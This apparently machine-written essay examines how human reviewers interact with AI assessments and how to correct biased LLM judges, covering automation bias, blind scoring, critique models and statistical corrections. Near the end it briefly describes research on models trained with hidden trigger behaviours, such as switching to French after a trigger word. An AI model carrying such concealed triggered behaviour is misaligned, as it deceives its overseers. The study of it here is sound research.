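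Quotes probably work better because they can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who reads that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day can decide for herself whether a sentence about strawberries is accurate. If she also reads the model's conclusion, she may check whether its argument sounds reasonable instead of whether the sentence is accurate.

The best display also depends on which items reviewers receive. If each display had the same effects on all 1,918 sentences, where the model was right 87.7% of the time, the full explanation would raise individual accuracy by about 11 points and quotes by about 7. An organisation that tested both on an unsorted sample would choose the full explanation, then use it on the doubtful items where quotes work better. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays beat quotes where the model's confidence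 was higher.

Other displays were less successful. Raters who saw the overall verdict with the model's confidence did significantly worse when the model was wrong. Those who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference fell just short of significance. Search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, and neither did a "debate" in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. Raters may have ignored these displays. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

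The evidence for quotes is promising but not conclusive. Their advantage over no help had a *p*-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine displays with the unaided group. Every display also slowed raters down, and quotes did so considerably, perhaps because raters followed the links. Quotes may therefore improve accuracy partly by making raters spend longer on each sentence.

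Other research also suggests that explanations can make people less critical. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with an explanation. Much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a planned replication.

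The evidence on showing confidence is more mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Having the AI ask people questions had a similar benefit. One possible reason for the different result at Google DeepMind is that the model's confidence on the 280 sentences ranged only from 50% to 62%, so it was little help to raters in deciding which verdicts to trust. Confidence may be more useful on unsorted items, where it varies more.

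Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right, a much stronger incentive than the small prize Beck and colleagues offered for checking emissions figures. Unaided raters with the bonus did better on the sentences the model had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong.

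### Raters with more practice

The benefit of quotes disappeared in a later wave of the experiment. By then, many raters had practised on this task or similar ones, and individual unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Weaker raters dropping out could also explain some of this rise.

Unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Showing them quotes made no significant difference, but showing them the model's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing the doubtful sentences to people still worked. When unaided raters decided those sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when raters saw quotes and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

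Given these results, the earlier 91.3% is not a reliable measure of what quotes add, though it is a real result for the raters who achieved it. It came from an additional round open to people who had already taken part, and the researchers compared it with the 89.3% that less practised people had achieved without help. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of quotes and practice. In the later wave, where both groups had practised, quotes added only 0.2 points.

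A medical study also suggests that help affects beginners and experts differently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging blood vessels) in brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with AI, but the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66% (not statistically significant). Very experienced readers found 94% alone and 97% with AI. Unlike the fact-checkers, readers at every level worked faster with help, with the average time per scan falling from 179 to 136 seconds.

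An organisation should repeat its test as reviewers gain experience, because a display that helps new reviewers may later waste their time or mislead them. The model will change too, and a better model may make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to look for.

### Judging before seeing the AI's assessment

If seeing a model's verdict makes reviewers more likely to agree with it, an obvious precaution is to have them judge the item first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented criminal cases. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people each read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment of each case, supposedly from an AI, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where it contradicted the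 statements.

Half of the participants gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's assessment and chose whether to confirm or change it. The others did these steps in the opposite order. The second experiment had 260 participants and used nine cases, in three of which the AI's assessment was wrong. The table shows how many participants were right when the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
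|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own judgement without the AI on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| First experiment, verdict with the AI on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Second experiment, all three verdicts right with the AI on screen | 31.3% | 29.5% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment made much better independent judgements, but most of the advantage vanished once they saw it. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first had the right answer, but only 32 still had it after seeing the AI's wrong assessment.

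*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates the results of these experiments by citing them as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a machine when they see its assessment first. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. They noticed that something was wrong and compromised, like the Greek teachers who corrected only part of a wrong mark.

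The order mattered less when the AI was right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of participants who saw the AI's assessment first correctly judged both cases that the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. The larger second experiment found no significant difference. Showing the assessment first may therefore do more harm when it is wrong than good when it is right, but the results aren't consistent enough to say how much more.

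Earlier experiments were more favourable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants who decided before seeing it were more accurate and followed it less than those who saw it first. The benefit may depend on how easily people can defend their first answer. Someone who has identified the rice as the main source of carbohydrates has a specific reason to keep her answer, while someone who has weighed several witnesses may be less sure.

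### Showing advice only after a disagreement

Reviewers could also decide first and see the model's answer only if it differs from theirs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI that was 92.5% accurate judged the same pairs. Each participant judged some pairs without advice, some with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and some where the AI's answer appeared only after they had given a different one.

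People were more accurate with advice than without it, whether they saw it from the start or only after a disagreement. The reported errors imply 92.3% accuracy in the first case, compared with 93.2% in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the two designs had different effects when the results are split by whether the AI was right.

| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
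|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 72% | 62% |

(These figures also follow from the errors that the researchers report.)

By the test at the start of this section, showing advice only after a disagreement was the worse choice on the pairs that the AI got wrong. Kokje and colleagues point out that people got no warning when they had made the same mistake as the AI, which happened on 26% of those pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because people's first decisions were right on the other 74%, slightly more than the 72% in the group that saw the advice from the start. They then gave up the right answer on 12% of the pairs when they saw that the AI disagreed. Without these changes, people who judged first would have done as well as the other group or slightly better.

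The AI made only three mistakes in each block of 40 pairs, so the figures for wrong advice rest on about 260 decisions in each design. With a less accurate AI, people might also learn to distrust its disagreements. Even so, an organisation should send a random sample of agreed items to another blind reviewer rather than take a reviewer's agreement with the model as confirmation, since this design would otherwise never reveal shared errors.

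Letting people decide when to see advice did not help either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 participants asked for the AI's answer on about 27% of pairs. They were more likely to follow an answer they had asked for, whether it was right or wrong. Higher accuracy on some pairs cancelled out lower accuracy on others, so overall performance was no better than when everyone saw the answer.

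### The cost of judging first

If reviewers score each item before seeing the model's score, they lose all the time that pre-scores are meant to save. In the earlier cost example, scoring an item from scratch takes 60 seconds and reviewing a pre-score takes 51 on average. A reviewer who scores the item herself and then spends 10 seconds comparing her score with the model's takes 70 seconds. If she sees the model's score only when the two scores disagree, which happens on 30% of items, and spends 20 seconds on each of those, the average is 66 seconds.

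Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a similar trade-off with eight professionals who mark brief interruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The AI helped either from the start or as a check after the person had finished. The later check gave more accurate counts of interruptions but took longer. Most participants preferred help from the start.

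The gain in accuracy warrants some caution. Kraft and colleagues measured it against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so anyone who moved towards the AI's answers would tend to score better. With only eight participants, one unusually good or slow worker could also affect the results. But the extra time is easy to believe, because people who work alone first must do the whole task before getting any help.

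An organisation can limit the extra reviewing time by having reviewers score only a sample of items before seeing the model's score. If they do this for 10% of items and review pre-scores on the rest, the average time per item rises from 51 to about 53 seconds. The sample also provides blind scores to compare with the model's. These are the most useful information from the slower procedure, but they are lost if the organisation saves only the revised scores.

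*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test of language models on business cases, keeps these stages separate. A human grader first reads the case and an expert's solution, then writes at least three grading criteria before seeing the model's answer. She marks which criteria the answer meets, and only then sees the LLM judge's score and reasoning. Finally, she compares the two sets of criteria and says which score she prefers.

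Reading the model judge's reasons can still influence the reviewer's final preference. But her original criteria and score are on record, so researchers can compare them with the judge's without relying on that preference. If she changes her mind, they can also see whether she found a mistake in her own work or only moved closer to the judge. If the scores differ on an important item, a third person can decide between them without knowing which came from the model.

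### Written critiques

A model can also help reviewers by pointing out possible faults without giving a score. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is still a useful early example of this method's strengths and weaknesses. In it, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find bugs in code. CriticGPT quoted a passage of code and explained what might be wrong with it.

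The researchers compared CriticGPT's critiques of code with those of contractors from the group that reviewed answers for training ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases when the errors in the code had occurred naturally, and in more than 80% when people had inserted the bugs deliberately.

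Neither set of errors was typical of what reviewers would face. An earlier reviewer had found each of the natural errors, so the set contained none that people tend to miss. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder for people to find, but contractors, not a model, had made them. The contractors also tried to choose bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, which makes the critic's success on them more impressive.

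The study also included teams, in which a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Their critiques were also more complete than those of people working alone. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so they were better at removing the critic's false alarms than at finding what it had missed. The teams still reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people working alone.

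In another test, the critic looked for problems in answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that the critic found real problems, but the comparison isn't equal, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged and the critiques may have persuaded some people to judge too harshly.

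McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones. If a critic always flags one harmless programming style, reviewers who use that critic may mark the style down, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to avoid the style. Asking reviewers to look for faults also gives them no reason to consider any the critic didn't mention.

In the later fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, raters did best with evidence they could judge for themselves. When the model was wrong, they did worst if they saw its reasoning and verdict. This suggests that a code critic could improve its critiques by giving the reviewer a test input that should make the program fail. Running it would quickly expose many invented bugs, although it wouldn't help with bugs the critic had overlooked.

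### Letting people choose the facts

People and models could also do different parts of the job, so that reviewers don't have to check a model's score. In one such method, people decide which facts, called nuggets, a good answer must contain, and the model checks each answer for them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay by a developer of this method, argues that it uses people's expertise where it matters and leaves the repetitive reading to the model.

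For the question about the seasons, an expert might list three facts: the Earth's axis is tilted, the tilt changes how much sunlight each hemisphere receives, and the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. The model would then check hundreds of answers for each fact. Like the reference answers at TREC, the list doesn't depend on a pre-score and works for any number of answers. Two reviewers can also settle a disagreement more easily, because they can look for one fact in the text without first agreeing on what a score of 8 means.

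However, the list limits what the model can find. The earlier answer about the seasons could contain all three facts and still make its false claim about the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a score based only on required facts would not fall. The expert would need to add common mistakes to the list or have someone check separately for false claims.

The model can also make systematic errors when it looks for the facts. Suppose it misses 5% of the facts that an answer contains and wrongly gives credit for 20% of those it lacks. If *p* is the share of facts that are really present, the model reports an average of

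0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

With generous matching, an answer with 40% of the facts would score 50%, while one with 80% would still score 80%. This helps weak answers most and narrows the gap between these two from 40 points to 30. A similar effect may explain GPT-4.1's leniency at TREC in 2025.

A more basic objection is that people often don't know all their criteria until they start grading. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, calls this criteria drift. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and several ways of checking them, with a short program or an LLM judge. People grade a sample of outputs, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with their grades. Grading helped users work out what they wanted, and some of their criteria depended on the outputs they saw.

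This makes it risky to finalise a list of facts before anyone has read an answer. An expert may forget an important fact until one answer includes it, or realise that she has required something no reasonable person would mention. The business test has the same problem, because its graders write their criteria before seeing the model's answer. This keeps the answer from influencing the criteria, but it also means graders can't use what they learn from the answer to improve them.

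Criteria drift also complicates the case for having reviewers score before they see the model's score. A reviewer who changes her score after seeing it may have deferred to the model, or its comments may have made her notice something she now considers important. Ignoring all such changes would discard real improvements, but accepting them all would let the model's tendencies become part of the standard.

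A practical compromise is to let reviewers revise the list of criteria on a small trial set before they see any of the model's scores. The trial answers should come from several systems, with their names hidden, so that the list doesn't favour one system's style. Reviewers then fix the list, and the model applies it to every answer, including those in the trial. Rescoring old answers after each revision would be expensive without a model, but is cheap with one. If reviewers later find that the list lacks an important fact, they can add it and have the model rescore everything, so that every answer is still judged by the same standard.

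## Estimating the model's bias from a blind sample

An organisation that mainly needs an accurate average can have the model score everything and ask people to blind-score only a random sample. The average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample shows how far to correct the model's average on everything else.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, the estimate is

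mean(*M* over *N* items) + mean(*H* − *M* over *n* items)

As before, *M* is the pre-score and *H* the blind human score. *N* items have only a pre-score, while *n* items have both. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. The squared standard error is

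Var(*H* − *M*)/*n* + Var(*M*)/*N*

compared with Var(*H*)/*n* for the blind scores alone. *N* is usually so large that the first part dominates, so precision depends on how much the differences vary, not on how big they are on average. Judge B in the earlier example added exactly two points to every answer, which would make its scores as useful here as perfect ones.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.2 out of 10, and people blind-score another 400 random answers from the same source. On those 400, the human scores average 0.5 points below the model's. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 1.2. The corrected average is 7.2 − 0.5, or 6.7, with a standard error of √(1.2²/400 + 2²/10,000), or 0.063. The 400 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.10. Without the model, people would have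 to score 1,000 answers to reach the same precision.

Blind-scoring a sample saves much more labour than post-editing can. At the earlier rates of 60 seconds for a blind score and 51 for a review, blind-scoring 400 answers takes about 7 hours, while reviewing 10,000 takes about 142. But the blind sample corrects only the average, so it doesn't help a student who wants to know whether her own mark is right.

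### If the graders see the pre-scores

If the graders see the model's score on each of the 400 answers and give it a weight of 0.6, every difference shrinks to 40% of its blind size. The average difference becomes −0.2 instead of −0.5, and the standard deviation of the differences falls from 1.2 to 0.48. The table assumes that the model's average on the 400 answers is also 7.2 and that the deserved average is 6.7.

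| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pre-scores, no correction | 7.2 | 0.020 | 7.16 to 7.24 |
| 400 blind scores, no model | 6.7 | 0.100 | 6.50 to 6.90 |
| Pre-scores corrected with 400 blind scores | 6.7 | 0.063 | 6.58 to 6.82 |
| Pre-scores corrected with 400 reviewed scores | 7.0 | 0.031 | 6.94 to 7.06 |

Showing graders the pre-scores halves the standard error and moves the estimate more than halfway back to the model's uncorrected average. The deserved average is then almost ten standard errors away from the estimate. Anyone who compared the two studies by their confidence intervals would choose the wrong one, and reviewing more answers would only narrow the interval around 7.0. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the model, but they assume that the human measurements are the gold standard, and reviewed scores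 violate that assumption.

The organisation could try to correct the estimate by dividing the average difference by 0.4, which works if it knows the weight exactly. If it believed the weight was 0.5 or 0.7, it would arrive at 6.8 or 6.5. Measuring the weight well takes a separate experiment, so scoring blind in the first place is simpler.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example of how little extra efficiency helps while a bias remains. It measured the share of the truly best systems that a ranking method found with a limited number of judge verdicts. Choosing the most informative comparisons raised this share from 0.50 to only 0.51. Allowing for the judge's bias raised it to 0.61 without those comparisons and to 0.82 with them.

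### How many human scores a judge can replace

The reduction from 1,000 human scores to 400 depends on a strong correlation between human and model scores. The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of 0.82. If it were 0.3, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.12, which is worse than the 0.10 from using the human scores alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by adapting to the quality of the predictions. It multiplies every pre-score in the formula by a factor *λ*, which the evaluator estimates from the data:

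mean(*λM* over *N* items) + mean(*H* − *λM* over *n* items)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. At a correlation of 0.3, the best choice of *λ* lowers the standard error to 0.096, so using the model no longer makes the estimate worse but barely improves it.

When *N* is very large, the share of human scores that this method saves is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.82 saves about two-thirds and one of 0.3 saves 9%. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* would save about a third of the human scores for image generation but only 2–3% for outreach messages and acronyms. These figures are rough because the study used rank correlations with the average of three raters. For the two writing tasks, though, an organisation would do almost as well by having people score a sample without using a judge.

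Judges are also least helpful for testing the strongest new models. Florian Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is also right 90% of the time, so it makes ten mistakes. The judge is most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones, but even then only half of its rejections are real errors. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it reduces the human labels needed by 44%. Other patterns of ten mistakes help less. If the judge missed five wrong answers and rejected five right ones, the reduction would be only 20%.

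The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. A judge with a reference answer may be right about 95% of the time on questions that the model answers correctly only 60% of the time. Developers who use an older judge to test a new model on easy questions face the opposite situation and should expect to need nearly as many human labels as before.

### Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

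For judges that only pass or fail an answer, there is another way to correct the result. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the judge passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the judge passes a share *p* of all answers, the true accuracy is

(*p* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with *t* and *f* estimated from a human-labelled sample. It also shows that the direction of the judge's bias depends on the system being judged. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It will report 48% for a system with a true accuracy of 40%, and 76% for one with a true accuracy of 80%. It overstates the accuracy of any system below about 67% and understates it for any system above that. The formula gives the right accuracy for both systems, but an evaluator who measured the bias on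 the weaker one and subtracted 8 points from both results would put the stronger one at 68%, further from its true accuracy than the uncorrected 76%.

The paper says existing evaluations typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. The interval should cover the uncertainty in *t* and *f* as well as in *p*. If 40% of answers are right but the judge passes 48% of 2,000, an interval based only on the uncertainty in *p* is 46% to 50%, which excludes the true value. If people labelled 200 right and 200 wrong answers to estimate *t* and *f*, the corrected interval is about 34% to 46%. Treating *t* and *f* as exactly known would halve its width, because most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the small labelled sample. Running the judge on another 10,000 answers would therefore barely narrow the interval.

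*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a system fails too often, but adjusts the limit rather than the judge's reported failure rate. Suppose a company allows a failure rate of 10%, and its judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of acceptable answers. If a system fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%, of its answers. A system with 12% of its answers flagged might therefore be acceptable, although the company would want some margin for chance.

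### How many answers people should score, and which

An evaluator may also want to know whether the model is biased at all. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.3 points at the 5% significance level, and the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. She needs about

(2.8 × 1.2 / 0.3)²

or 126, blind scores. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) Halving the bias she wants to detect would quadruple the number.

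Testing whether the bias differs between two kinds of answer requires a larger sample, because both averages are uncertain. To detect a difference of 0.3 points in bias between long and short answers, she needs about 251 of each, or four times as many in total. If she scored only 63 of each, she would detect that difference about 29% of the time. A small validation study that reports no significant difference between groups may therefore have had little chance of finding one.

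The answers that people score must come from a random sample. Evaluators may prefer to have people score suspicious-looking answers, since these contain more mistakes, and routing by confidence produces this kind of sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes this as a realistic case in its simulations of small evaluations. Suppose a tenth of the answers look suspicious, and the model overrates those by 2 points and the rest by a third of a point. Its average bias is 0.5 points, but an evaluator who sampled only suspicious answers would subtract 2 points and report 5.2 instead of 6.7.

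She can still give extra attention to some kinds of answer by using stratified sampling. She divides the answers into groups (strata), takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's average difference by the group's share of all the answers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are long. The model overrates long answers by an average of 1.4 points and short ones by 0.4, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. The overall correction is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × (−1.4), or −0.5.

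| How people divide 400 blind scores | Standard error of the bias on long answers | Standard error of the overall correction |
|---|---|---|
| At random (about 360 short, 40 long) | 0.19 | 0.062 |
| 300 short, 100 long | 0.12 | 0.064 |
| 200 short, 200 long | 0.08 | 0.077 |

Scoring 100 long answers instead of about 40 gives a much better estimate of the bias on long answers and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. An equal split reduces overall precision more. It also makes the weights essential, since a plain average over 200 long and 200 short answers would give a correction of −0.9.

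The bias in each group also matters because an overall correction can make some scores worse. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave long answers 0.9 points too high and short ones 0.1 too low. The average over all 10,000 would be right, but a system that writes mostly long answers would still have an unfair advantage. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies from group to group.

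### Human standards and new models

A blind sample can only correct the model's average to match the graders' standard, so any bias the graders have, including one they share with the model, stays in the result.

Hiding the model's score may not be enough to keep graders impartial if they know which system wrote each answer. In the main experiment of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people read a description of a chatbot and then used it. The description named a stronger model than the real one for some people and a weaker one for others. Before they started, people told it was the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those told it was the weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work. Graders who score single answers may be harder to influence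 than these people, who rated a chatbot as a whole, but it is still easy to hide the name of the system that wrote each answer.

Corrections also go out of date. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* predicted in 2023 that changing the judge would probably shift absolute scores more than the results of pairwise comparisons, which is a reason to take a new blind sample with each new judge.

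Changing the model being judged can also make the correction wrong, even if the judge stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because a correction that suits one may not suit the other. Suppose the judge that passes 20% of wrong answers passes 30% of a new model's, because that model's mistakes are more plausible. If the new model's true accuracy is 40%, the old correction would put it at 49%. The paper advises evaluators to report which correction they used, how they chose the labelled sample, how large it was, and the confidence intervals. They should also justify any correction they share between models, which is hard to do without fresh labels for the new model.

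### How three papers from 2026 checked their judges

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or use informal remedies, such as combining several prompts. Three papers from 2026 went further and compared their judges with human raters.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested two ways of getting a language model to describe a hidden behaviour it had learned in training, such as answering in French after a trigger word. LLM judges decided whether each description was right. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used GPT-5 to score what people produced with their chatbots. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, asked 16 models to help with research misconduct, and GPT-5.5 decided whether each response was a refusal.

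| | Kutsyk and Zieliński | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Meguimtsop and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that raters checked | 173, 97 and 69, for three judges | 54 for each of three tasks | 997 |
| Raters per item | Up to six, two of them AI models | Three | Three |
| Blind to the judge's verdicts | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Comparison between groups | Corrected rates for each behaviour and method | Bias for each model family | Agreement for each type of request |
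| Corrected results | Yes, in an appendix | No | No |

Kutsyk and Zieliński went furthest in correcting their results. They sampled a fixed number of responses for each combination of behaviour, method and verdict, then weighted the raters' votes by how common each kind of response was. The judge that matched descriptions to behaviours gave about 25% more positive verdicts than the human majority. By the judges' labels, the older method invented behaviours in 59% of responses and the new one in 29%, a ratio of 2.03. The ratio fell to 1.27 with the volunteers' labels and to 1.67 with all the raters' labels. The new method still did better, but the paper's claim that it "roughly halves" invented behaviours is too generous, because the corrected ratios imply a reduction of between a fifth and two-fifths.

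Some of their corrections rest on very few human labels. For one behaviour, the judge accepted 3% of the new method's descriptions and 9% of the older method's. The corrected rates were 40% and 15%, which reversed the order. Raters checked only about seven of the 97% of the new method's descriptions that the judge had rejected. Each of the seven therefore represented about 14% of all the new method's descriptions, and changing one label could move the corrected rate by 14 points. The paper acknowledges the small numbers but gives no confidence intervals for the corrected rates. The reversal is a good reason to collect more labels, but not to conclude that the new method is better on that behaviour.

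*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested directly for bias between groups. Its judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, on a scale from 1 to 5, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that doesn't show the judge was unbiased. The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.37. If the real difference were 0.18, a study of this size would find a significant result less than half the time.

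A bias of this kind would not have changed the study's conclusion that descriptions had no effect on quality, because equal numbers of people in each model family saw each kind of description. It could more easily have affected the conclusion that stronger models led to better work. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the strongest models, and the human check compared model families rather than stronger and weaker models. If the judge favoured work made with GPT-5, it would have exaggerated the advantage of the stronger models.

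Meguimtsop and colleagues had by far the largest human sample, but they reported only agreement between the judge and the raters. Kappa was 0.857 overall and 0.545 for "Covert" requests, which disguised the misconduct in ordinary research language. Kappa averaged 0.76 across the five types of request when each was measured separately. Pooling them raises the figure, partly because harmless requests had their own pair of labels, which the judge could not confuse with the labels for misconduct.

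The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge counts too many refusals or too few. The judge classified 45% of responses to Covert requests as refusals, and it disagreed with the human majority on 22% of the Covert responses that people checked. If the disagreements were evenly balanced, the true refusal rate would be close to 45%. If they all went in one direction, it could be as low as 23% or as high as 68%. The paper compared the direction of disagreements between its two judges and found that GPT-5.5 reported refusals by OpenAI's models about one percentage point more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. This suggests little favouritism between the two, but both could be too lenient or too strict by human standards.

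The researchers could settle this without more labels by counting how many of the 44 or so disagreements on Covert requests were responses that the judge labelled as refusals and people labelled as compliance, and how many were the reverse. With about 200 human labels, the corrected refusal rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. That is hardly better than using the human labels alone, because the judge agrees with people too weakly on these requests to add much. But it is far narrower than the 45-point range that is consistent with the agreement figure.
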